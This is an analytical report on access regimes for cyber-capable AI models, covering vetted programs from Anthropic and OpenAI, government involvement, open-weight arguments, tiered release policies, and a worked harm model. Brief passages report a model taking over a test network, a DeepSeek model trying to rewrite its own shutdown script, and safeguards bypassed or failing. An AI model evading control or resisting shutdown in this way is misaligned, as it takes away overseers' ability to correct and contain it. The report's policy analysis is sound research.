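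A well-known testing company can prove itself with one item, such as a recognized accreditation or full membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams. Anthropic has a separate route for smaller firms without such proof. They need all of the following:

- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about their testing services
- at least two testers with certifications in offensive security
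- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

The firm in this example could do that. A two-month-old start-up could not, but it might still qualify, because a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued vulnerability also counts as proof. A freelance tester cannot get Red Team Access. Meeting the criteria does not guarantee approval.

While it waits, the firm can use Defense Access if it qualifies. The first approval covers only the firm's own code and systems. Testing a hospital's network for a fee is external use, which needs a second application that the firm can submit only after the first succeeds. The firm has to describe how the service runs and name a company officer who signs off on it. Its staff must operate the model themselves, and the hospital may receive only finished work that they have reviewed. The second decision takes about a week,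 so even at the target speeds the firm waits about three weeks in total before it can use the relaxed model for a client. Serving clients without the second approval is grounds for removal.

An administrator then assigns the access to a separate workspace and adds people from the team named in the application. Every administrator in the organization counts toward the limit of 75, and if the firm exceeds it, all its workspaces lose access until the firm is back under the limit. Anthropic concedes that the filters will sometimes block permitted work even after access is granted.

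### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a limited set of organizations. In April it announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less and can analyze compiled software without the source code. OpenAI said it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised clear, objective criteria and more automation. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named participants including Bank of America, Cisco and SpecterOps, and announced $10 million in credits for defenders, which the company hoped would also reach smaller teams.

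The program is now part of a product line called Daybreak and has two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorized attacks. Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI says they need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, and that those already in the program had until October 1 to meet the new account requirements.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
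| Tier open to individuals | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue |
| Fewer refusals on the newest eligible models | In every tier, to different degrees | Only with Daybreak Red |
| Specialized cyber models | None; Mythos is included in every tier | GPT-5.6 Cyber with Red; GPT-6 Cyber needs further approval |
| Offering access to customers | Separate approval for some products | Not allowed; there is a separate partner program |
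| Data retention | Required, with exemptions | Approval does not include zero retention |

The second row matters most to small defenders. A freelance researcher with Daybreak Blue gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but not from GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that took over AISI's test network in every run. OpenAI began with the broader program, but by late 2026 Anthropic was offering individuals fewer refusals on its newest Mythos model. However, the two companies may mean different things by a relaxed safeguard, and no published test compares what Blue and Defense Access users can do.

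OpenAI's criteria have also become less mechanical than its April promise suggested. OpenAI now considers "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem" alongside identity, risk and intended use. That ability is harder to verify than identity, and the criterion probably favors applicants who are already prominent.

### Project Glasswing and its results

Project Glasswing was more selective, since Anthropic chose the members. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the program launched on April 7 with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. On June 2 it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies, bringing the total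 to about 200. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of which count toward the partners' total of more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one Firefox release while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found two releases earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. This suggests that the restricted model found flaws the public one had missed, although the two releases were not identical tests.

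Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and this time outsiders checked some of the results. Its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, examined 1,752 of the vulnerabilities the model had rated as serious. About 91% were real and 62% were serious. The model is good at finding flaws but often rates them as more serious than they are, and the volunteers who maintain the software have to sort through its findings. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Of the 530 serious bugs Anthropic had reported to maintainers by May 22, only 75 had been fixed.

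That number drew criticism. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) found "something fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and asked the public to trust it. The post also rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

In its defense, Anthropic says that publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. By convention, researchers wait 90 days before disclosing a flaw, or about 45 days after a fix, and most of the bugs were still inside that window. Anthropic also published cryptographic hashes for many of them. Once it reveals the details, anyone can use the hashes to confirm that it had written them down by the earlier date. This answers part of the complaint because it prevents Anthropic from inventing discoveries afterwards, but until then outsiders can't judge how serious the hidden flaws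 are. The Mozilla result counts against Schneier's claim about the model, but outsiders would need to run several models on the same code to settle it.

The low number of fixes raises a harder problem than secrecy. Businesses using Anthropic's public model Claude Opus 4.7 patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and Anthropic says they were faster largely because they were repairing their own code. Access seems to help most when it goes to someone who can make the repair. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* similarly argues that the benefit of trusted access depends on quick prioritization and effective repair. A program that measures its success by vulnerabilities found could therefore overstate how much it has improved security.

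In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the Specialized Access tier. By then, individual researchers could apply to use a Mythos model with fewer refusals, which six months earlier had been limited to about 50 chosen organizations.

### Government-approved customers

US officials also helped decide who got access. By early May, the White House had opposed an Anthropic plan to widen access to Mythos, according to Insurance Journal (2026). On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

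Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the bypass behind the order as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. If that is accurate, the government treated a request that defenders make every day as evidence of a failed safeguard. A rule based on nationality also gives up the main advantage of vetting, because it treats a hospital in Canada the same as a criminal gang.

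On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers approved by the Trump administration, and Anthropic received permission to restore Mythos 5 to about 100 defenders and infrastructure providers. The German broadcaster DW reported that the administration did not disclose how it had chosen the organizations that got Mythos 5 back. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, who objected that appointees were "deciding who's in and who's out" without a law or a process. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported extensive safety testing but wrote that he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

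It was unclear whether the government was choosing the partners. Quartz (2026) relayed a CNBC report that a new program called Gold Eagle would require government approval for every partner in a model launch. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve releases and that companies decide their timing and scope. The June executive order, published in the Federal Register, falls between the two accounts. It says developers may volunteer to "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners".

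The completed framework did not clear this up, because the White House kept it private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that companies left out of the meeting did not know what the framework contained, and that nobody had said whether foreign governments could become trusted partners. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said membership may be one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, describing the arrangement as a "de facto licensing regime". Smaller laboratories told Nolan they feared that customers would come to prefer government-approved models from the large companies.

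There is still a reasonable case for official involvement. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* notes that developers design their programs without classified intelligence about threats, and that federal agencies and infrastructure operators seemed less involved in them. A government could correct both problems. Its involvement doesn't require secret criteria, and a rejected hospital would struggle to fix its application without knowing why it failed.

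Letting the companies choose who gets access creates a conflict of interest. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which scans code for flaws, and it also decides which outside firms may build security products on its less restricted models. OpenAI has its own security suite and similar power over its partners. Competitors may worry about this even if neither company abuses its position. Shevlane anticipated the complaint that structured access concentrates power in technology companies, and replied that developers could hand access decisions to others or governments could regulate them. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run work like Glasswing, and Trahan wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI. For now, the companies make most of the decisions, with officials involved at the top.

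### Exclusion, privacy and delay

A local clinic with no security staff has little use for any of these programs. Security executive Jaya Baloo argues in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that restricting cyber-capable models can widen the gap between well-resourced organizations and everyone else. Members of the team that coined "differential access" wrote in Lawfare that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete strategy for turning access into protection for the organizations that need it most.

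Supporters can reply that the clinic benefits indirectly. It probably runs software from Microsoft or Apple, so when they fix a flaw, the clinic is protected too if it installs the update. This is a good argument for starting with the large suppliers. But their updates won't fix a clinic's misconfigured network, which no supplier will inspect. Anthropic itself also expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools.

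Foreign defenders face further obstacles. Glasswing expanded to countries friendly to the United States, including France, India and Japan, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Even a program open to everyone can accidentally exclude people if it requires a certificate that their country does not issue. Wybitul suggests manual approval for such cases, which would help but takes staff time, and reviews are already running late.

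Vetted access threatens privacy because a provider that ties real names to requests can track what people are working on, and a leak would expose them. The risk is unusually high in security work, where a testing firm's conversations may describe exactly how to break into its clients' systems. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and auditing tools that protect identities, and Anthropic's planned customer-controlled storage would reduce the amount of sensitive data in one place. But monitoring requires the provider to see some of what users do. Anthropic says that keeping data on Fable 5 for 30 days carries "real costs for us with customers", and OpenAI warns that its permissive models may not be available where it can't see how people use them. The loss of privacy is justified only if these records help providers catch misuse.

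Delay is easier to deal with, because a hospital can enroll before it needs access. Its security worker may have only days between a published fix and the first attacks, so a two-day review is too slow if she applies after the fix appears. But early enrollment does not protect her from suddenly losing access. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that customers across the security industry were frustrated when Anthropic switched off its models in June. A defender who relies on one monitored model needs a second one ready, which may well be an open-weight model.

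### A clinic or a professional license?

The programs supply a model much as a supervised clinic supplies a drug. The provider keeps control of the model, monitors its use, adjusts access to suit each person, and can end access at any time. In return, the user gets something better than the unsupervised alternative. Daybreak Blue and Defense Access most resemble such a clinic because individuals can join without belonging to an approved institution.

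Admission works more like professional licensing than like enrollment at a drug clinic. Anthropic admits a testing firm because the firm has certified staff, real clients and permission to attack the systems it tests. The background checks, limits on permitted work and threat of removal all have counterparts in medicine or law. Evidence from licensed professions may therefore be a better guide to who misuses vetted access than evidence from drug clinics. Clinics are still the better comparison for whether a legal supply draws people away from an unmonitored one.

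These are weak licenses. A public authority usually licenses doctors under published rules and must give reasons for revoking a license, whereas Anthropic reserves the decision for itself. A doctor's license is also valid at any hospital in the territory it covers, but Anthropic's approval does not extend to OpenAI's models, or even to another Anthropic account owned by the same company, so the small testing firm has to prove itself again each time.

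## The case for open access

Advocates of open access would spare the small testing firm these checks by letting anyone download strong models. They argue that refusals, bans and lists of approved users all fail because, within months, somebody publishes the weights of a model that can do the same work. They think a hospital is safest when defenders everywhere have strong models of their own. Advocates want openness to be the default, but few want every model published regardless of what it can do. They offer several arguments for this position, some stronger than others.

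### The defender's handicap

Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, argues that safeguards hold back only the people who respect them. Attackers "obviously don't respect any guardrails", he told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. An attacker can use a stolen account or an illegal reseller, but a hospital's security worker will not. A refusal therefore delays the attacker and adds to the attacker's expenses, but it may leave the security worker without the tool altogether. Delangue was speaking just after Hugging Face had investigated a break-in with GLM-5.2 because hosted models had refused to help. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) calls this "the asymmetry problem".

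*Cybersecurity*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), argues that restrictions at best delay determined hackers and at worst leave defenders at a relative disadvantage. If a restriction slows attackers by a tenth and defenders by half, for example, a hospital defending its network is worse off.

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, makes the stronger claim in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that openness has consistently favored defenders because they are more numerous and better coordinated. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) describes how openness can help. Securing software takes four steps: detecting a flaw, verifying it, coordinating the response and spreading the patch. An open project can share these steps among many people, while a closed product depends on one vendor for all of them. Keeping code secret also protects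 it less than it used to, because AI can help attackers work out what a program does without seeing its source.

This mechanism applies to open code and only partly to open weights. Nobody can read a model's parameters the way a programmer reads source code to repair a bug. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that the host of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, whereas a corrected open-weight model helps only those who choose to install it. Open weights do let defenders adapt a model and build on it. Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, worries that tighter release rules would hold back the startups and independent researchers who do this.

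Many in the industry share this view. Krikorian reports that more than 80 security leaders called the government's June order against Anthropic's models reckless. In July, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organizations to develop open security tools, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*.

Vetted access addresses much of the complaint if defenders enroll early. In his post *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI president Brockman advises security teams to get approved for Daybreak Blue and practice analyzing logs with it before they need it. With open weights, defenders would still have the advantage that no provider can cut them off in the middle of an attack, and they could keep their logs on their own machines. But open weights do little for a local clinic with no security staff, which can neither run a large open-weight model nor use a vetted one.

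Having more defenders than attackers also helps only if the defenders can fix bugs, and by late May open-source maintainers had fixed few of the ones Anthropic had reported to them. Krikorian calls the capacity to sort and patch bugs the scarce resource. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw and doesn't have to wait for a maintainer. If everyone gets a strong new model on the same day, attackers can use it immediately while defenders work through a backlog, which is a good reason to give defenders access first.

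### Months of delay

The inevitability argument holds that restrictions will not matter for long. In *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves*, Schneier (2026) assumed in June that rival frontier models were at most a few months behind Anthropic's and open models less than a year behind, and concluded that a ban would only delay the problem. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, have reached the same conclusion.

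Schneier adds that much of the capability lies in the "harness", the ordinary code around a model that gives it tools and directs its work. A Prague company used a smaller, cheaper model and a more sophisticated harness to reproduce the few Anthropic security results that outsiders could verify. Improving a harness doesn't take a data center, so a restriction on one powerful model leaves attackers another way to catch up.

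The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI*, published in July 2026, predicted that a shortage of chips and tighter controls on copying would slow China's laboratories by "months, or a year at most". Even an effective American ban on Chinese open-weight models would leave their makers a vast home market. The Economist also warned that if regulators held back several generations of models, the few people with access would gain great power, and everyone else would eventually face a sudden jump in capability, which is harder for societies to adapt to than gradual change.

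These arguments show that restriction is temporary, but it still helps defenders who use the time for repairs. Brockman defends OpenAI's policy of giving its cyber capabilities to trusted defenders first in this way, while conceding that open models followed only a few months behind. Much of the repair work doesn't require a restricted model. When Brockman had the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol check a simple personal website, it found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour. Brockman's company sells these tools, but the example suggests that many defenders could start now.

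Developers can also repeat the delay with each new model, giving defenders access first so that they can stay some months ahead indefinitely. The Economist itself favors an evaluation period followed by a staggered release to trusted institutions, so its objection is to a permanent block.

Schneier doubts that society will use the time well, because no institution can coordinate the response. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restrictions could draw money and attention away from patching. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Such a cut would waste the time gained. But the paper does not show that restricting models led to the proposed cut, and a government can restrict models and fund patching at once. The paper also concedes that a temporary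 restriction may have been right for Mythos.

### Who holds the switch

Stimson's main objection is that whoever controls access to the strongest models gains power over everyone who needs them, and may use it for purposes other than safety. This objection would hold even if restrictions reduced misuse. When Anthropic released Fable 5, requests that looked like attempts to copy the model's abilities went to a weaker model without the user being told. Anthropic apologized and made the switch visible two days later. The government's order to cut off foreigners came soon after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, so some people suspected a political motive. The order also showed other countries that Washington could cut off their access to American models.

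Krikorian objects that the government published no threshold or technical finding for that order and no way to appeal it, and writes, "The model was never the thing that needed governing. The switch was." AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that if open models always trail closed ones, businesses and public agencies will have to rent essential tools from a handful of companies, an arrangement it calls "digital feudalism". By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama.

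Among the arguments for open access, this is the strongest objection to vetted access as it now works, because companies and officials choose who gets in with little outside review. But better rules could fix much of the problem. Krikorian asks for a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest a decision and independent checks, and a vetted program could adopt all of them. Open weights add protection that rules can't, because nobody can revoke a downloaded copy.

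But they don't remove the dependence on a few suppliers. AI Frontiers concedes that perhaps only a few rich companies will be able to build frontier models, and that these companies may not keep giving the models away. Schneier proposes public funding for open models and harnesses, which would reduce the dependence on companies but leave governments in control of the budget.

### The burden of proof

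AI Frontiers also argues that anyone who wants to restrict open models should first produce good evidence. Regulators usually weigh the probability of a harm against its size, and the essay says they should also consider how confident they are in both estimates. A restriction would be justified only if a risk were unacceptable and no cheaper measure could reduce it. In August 2025, the essay judged the evidence too weak, saying that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages".

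The Zero Energy test and the autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks have made that judgment out of date for cyberattacks. Such evidence could meet a high threshold for restricting cyber capabilities without justifying limits on other uses of the same models.

The rule has a deeper problem with open weights, because the best evidence of harm may arrive only after release, when it is too late to act. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write that open-weight models come with "no undo button" and warn against treating the absence of a catastrophe as evidence of safety. Because a release is permanent and a delay is not, delaying a release should require less evidence than permanently banning it. AI Frontiers accepts part of this and would allow governments to require outside evaluations before release and a documented decision about the known risks.

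### Tiered openness

The middle proposals start from that concession and offer graded levels of access instead of a choice between open and closed. Özcan and colleagues would leave most models open. For a model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, they suggest limiting downloads to verified researchers, as some medical databases do, or letting researchers experiment in a "sandbox" without giving them the weights. They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier. Verified downloads are the weak point, because a single recipient could leak the weights and make them available to everyone.

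By late 2026, Chinese developers were writing such steps into their own policies. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues together with Zhipu AI, which now calls itself Z.ai. It weighs four things:

- where people will run the model
- who might misuse it
- what it enables them to do
- how much harm society can absorb

Developers should test what a skilled team could do with the weights after removing the safeguards, because such a team can then share its version with people who have no skill. An open-weight model therefore becomes dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. The framework recommends full release for low-risk models, restricted or staged release for the middle group, and suspension for models that cross a red line.

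Its example of a staged release is GLM-5.3, which went first to vetted security partners, then to a hosted service, and later to the public as weights. The staging gave defenders some time, but it did not prevent the publication of a model that can write Firefox exploits and whose safeguards failed against simple attacks.

DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, published its policy on December 3, 2026. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) and *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) describe three levels, which the company assigns separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control.

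| Level | Capability in that area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed ones | Analysis of red lines, mitigation and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | Documented safety margin below the red lines, and committee approval |

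Before publishing a model, DeepSeek will test it without the filters on its servers. According to ChinaTechNews, Concordia AI had found about a week earlier that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% of tests with them.

The levels turn the inevitability argument into company policy by giving the lightest review to models weaker than those people can already download, on the grounds that they add little risk. But once one company publishes a dangerous model, every weaker model drops to L1, so the least careful developer sets the standard. Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, even if each looks acceptable. DeepSeek's committee is also internal, and Liu doubts that companies will always keep voluntary promises under commercial pressure.

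American companies have moved toward a similar position. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), Anthropic supports open models where the risks are limited and wants mandatory safety tests for sufficiently powerful ones.

### Commercial sale and the supervised clinic

Advocates of open access and of harm reduction both expect dangerous use to continue under a ban, and both worry about its effects on everyone else. But they disagree about supervision. Staff at a supervised drug clinic know their patients, control the dose and can respond when something goes wrong. A shop that sells drugs legally serves any adult and does not monitor what happens afterward. Vetted access resembles the clinic because users are monitored, while open access is closer to the shop.

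Publishing weights gives up even more control than selling drugs in a shop does. A drug buyer has to come back for the next purchase, so lawmakers can later raise the age limit, tax the product or close the shop, but someone who has downloaded a model never has to return. A verified download resembles a prescription drug that the patient takes home, because the supplier checks who receives it but not how they use it.

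Open access allows more use, including more misuse, but relies on stronger defenses to reduce the harm from each misuse. The comparison with commercial drug sales is somewhat unfair to open access, because an open model can help a hospital protect itself, while selling heroin to one person does not protect another from an overdose. But the hospital benefits only if it, or whoever supplies its software, uses the model for this purpose.

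### China's supply of open weights

The argument that everyone will soon have these capabilities assumes that somebody will keep publishing them, and the leading open-weight models are Chinese. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness" in AI, which some observers took as a promise. But Xi also demanded "security and controllability" in the same speech, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing had not decided how to balance the two. Open releases bring Chinese companies users and prestige, and they suit companies that lack the chips to serve every customer. Webster thinks cyber threats to China's own interests could change how Beijing weighs openness against control.

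The Chinese government had already talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On October 16, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft could restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities, Chan (2026) reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters.

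The draft has two exceptions. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that it exempts technology already public through open source. This protects published weights but does not guarantee that companies may publish future ones. The draft also excludes access through an API, the connection by which software uses a hosted model, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Together, the exceptions would let China keep selling access to its strongest models abroad while withholding their weights. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal as a signal that Beijing can stop the release of open models, not that it has decided to. DeepSeek's December policy supports this interpretation by reaffirming the company's commitment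 to open weights.

If Beijing did stop new releases, the models already published would remain available, and American companies would still publish theirs. Because the best American open-weight model trails the best Chinese one by about three months, defenders would have about six months instead of three to prepare for each new capability.

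## What the three views disagree about, in a simple model

Much of the dispute over restriction, vetted access and open access is about quantities, such as how many refused attackers would find another model and how many admitted attackers a provider would catch. The simple model below, which is original to this report and uses invented numbers, illustrates which of these quantities matter and how they combine. It first compares refusing everyone with admitting vetted users, then treats open access as an extreme case.

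### Misuse alone

Suppose N people want to misuse a capability, for example to break into hospitals. With free use of the best hosted model, each would do h harm on average. The average includes failed attempts, so h is the chance of success multiplied by the damage a success does.

If the provider refuses all of them, a share d moves to a substitute, such as an open-weight model or a stolen account on a hosted model, and the rest give up. The substitute's relative power, u, is the harm a person can do with it as a fraction of h.

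**Harm per refused misuser = d × u × h**

A vetting program wrongly admits a share a of the misusers. Monitoring stops a share m of those before they do any harm.

**Harm per wrongly admitted misuser = (1 − m) × h**

The program refuses the other misusers, who then do the same harm as if everyone had been refused. They cancel out of the comparison, so the whole difference comes from the N × a people who got in:

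**Extra harm from vetted access = N × a × h × [(1 − m) − d × u]**

On misuse alone, vetted access therefore does less harm than refusal only if 1 − m is smaller than d × u.

| | d | u | d × u | Monitoring must stop more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many give up, and the substitute is weak | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 70% |
| Few give up, and the substitute is strong | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 19% |

In the first row, 100 refused attackers do as much harm as 30 who have unrestricted use of the hosted model. Monitoring would have to stop more than 70 of every 100 admitted attackers to prevent more harm than refusal does. In the second row, refusal prevents so little harm that even weak monitoring prevents more.

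The accuracy of the vetting, a, affects the size of the difference but not which policy does less harm. If monitoring falls short of the threshold, stricter vetting reduces the extra harm but does not produce a net reduction in harm.

This result holds only if monitoring ends the attempt, for example because the police arrest the attacker or the hospital gets a warning in time. If the provider only closes the account, the attacker is in the same position as a refused user and may move to a substitute. The harm per admitted misuser is then (1 − m) × h + m × d × u × h, which is at least d × u × h as long as the substitute is no stronger than the hosted model. Closing accounts therefore can't make vetted access safer than refusal when only misuse is counted.

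The values of d and u also have to describe the people who get through vetting, who may differ from the average misuser. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) separates sophisticated adversaries, who can steal weights or buy access through intermediaries, from opportunistic ones, who become more numerous as access gets easier. d × u may be close to 0 for an opportunist, but it is close to 1 for a state agency that already has an equivalent model, so refusing the agency achieves almost nothing. Sophisticated adversaries are probably more likely to get through vetting, because forging a company's credentials takes effort. That favors vetted access, since refusal would not have stopped them anyway, but they are also likely to be better at evading monitoring.

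### Adding the legitimate users

Refusals often fail to separate risky requests from safer ones. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of dual-use security tasks, found that five of seven closed models refused every request for an exploit or a proof of concept (code that demonstrates a flaw), including 157 lower-risk requests. A sixth model, Claude Opus 4.8, refused 93% of the lower-risk proofs of concept but only 76% of the higher-risk ones.

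Suppose that the vetting program admits L legitimate users and each gains b. They could have got a share c of that gain from substitutes anyway, so the program adds only the rest. Vetted access is better overall if its extra harm is smaller than this added benefit:

**N × a × h × [(1 − m) − d × u] < L × b × (1 − c)**

The inequality is a relative of Anderljung and Hazell's Misuse-Use Tradeoff, with displacement and monitoring as separate terms.

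Suppose vetting wrongly admits 5 of 100 misusers, each of whom would do 1,000 units of harm. Monitoring stops half of those admitted, and d × u is 0.3. Monitoring falls short of the 70% threshold, so vetted access adds harm: 5 × 1,000 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 1,000 units. But the program also serves 2,000 legitimate users, who gain 2 units each and could have got half of that gain elsewhere. The added benefit is therefore 2,000 × 2 × 0.5 = 2,000 units, which is more than the added harm.

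If each misuser would do 10,000 units of harm, the extra harm rises to 10,000 while the benefit stays at 2,000, so refusal is the better choice. The table shows how other changes affect the result.

| Case | Extra harm | Added benefit | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | Vetted access |
| h = 1,000, but monitoring only closes accounts | 1,750 | 2,000 | Vetted access |
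| h = 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | Refusal |
| h = 10,000, and vetting admits 1% of misusers | 2,000 | 2,000 | Tie |
| h = 10,000, and monitoring stops 70% | 0 | 2,000 | Vetted access |

A program can therefore be worthwhile even when its monitoring falls short of the first threshold, if a single misuse does limited damage. As h grows, the program needs much better vetting or monitoring to be worthwhile.

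*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a verbal version of this reasoning. Claude should imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. If they ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas, most are probably curious or careful, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should probably answer. In the model's terms, d × u is close to 1 and h is modest. But some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a million could do harm with the answer.

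The quantities u and c tend to rise together, because an open-weight model that serves an attacker well can also serve a hospital. As both approach 1, refusal prevents little harm and burdens legitimate users only slightly, so the choice of policy matters less. Critics who argue that refusals hurt defenders and hardly affect attackers need to explain why defenders can't use the same substitutes.

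Under Commey's assumptions, restriction gives sophisticated attackers an advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. In the paper's baseline, attackers take 1.05 years on average and defenders take 1.43, but these figures are illustrative, not measured. Defenders may be slower because of hardware and law. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized chips for running Kimi K3, far more than a small hospital is likely to own. The hospital could rent access instead, but only by legal means.

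### What the model leaves out

**People drawn in by sanctioned access.** The model holds N fixed, although the total-harm formula allows safer access to increase use. Someone who would never have attempted an attack without the program does no harm under refusal, so admitting that person adds the full (1 − m) × h. This effect is not inevitable. Opponents of sex education feared it would encourage early sexual activity, but the National Academies cite a review in which none of the 11 studies that examined the frequency of intercourse found a significant increase. Access that requires an identity check probably attracts few casual attackers, while an unrestricted release is more likely to attract them.

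**Misusers deterred by vetting.** Some would-be misusers will not apply because they would have to give their names. The model already counts those who use a substitute among the refused. If others drop their plans for fear of being identified, the model understates the case for vetting.

The model also treats a safeguard as something that either stops an attacker or does nothing. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) treats it as something that takes up an attacker's time. Clymer and colleagues estimate how long novices would spend on an attempt, how likely they would be to succeed in that time, and how much time evading safeguards and replacing banned accounts would take. An attacker gives up when the attempt takes more time than it seems worth. This approach is more realistic but needs more data, and Clymer and colleagues call their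 version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

The model does not count the intelligence gained from monitoring as a benefit of vetted access. An attacker whom the provider fails to stop still leaves a record, which may help the provider recognize the next attacker or warn other targets. Refusals produce some intelligence too, because the provider sees the refused request, but it usually cannot see what the person does afterwards.

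**Change over time.** The model describes a single moment. The central point of Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* is that any fixed capability rapidly becomes cheaper after someone first achieves it. Both d and u therefore tend to rise. Toner calls the interval before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to prepare, for example by helping infrastructure operators improve their security. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise urges society to reduce the damage done by a capability that has already spread, which means lowering h.

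The timing of a release also affects whether attackers or defenders get ahead. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which attackers must find a flaw and write an exploit, while defenders must find it, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for people to install it. Releasing a new model to everyone speeds up both sides, and withholding it leaves both with the old one. Only early access for defenders gives them an advantage over attackers. For Claude Mythos Preview, the paper calculates that the best head start is 24 weeks, which would make attacks about a fifth less frequent than an immediate public release would.

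That result depends on generous assumptions. A panel of AI personas estimated the models' abilities, and attackers neither get into the early-access program nor find a substitute during the head start. In the simple model, keeping attackers out of the program means that a is 0, so vetted access adds no harm and always comes out ahead. Commey allows for substitutes, and the result is less encouraging when defenders are slow. If attackers need three months on average to find a substitute and defenders need two years to put protection in place, a one-year head start has about an 11% chance of protecting the defenders first, and extending it indefinitely barely improves the odds.

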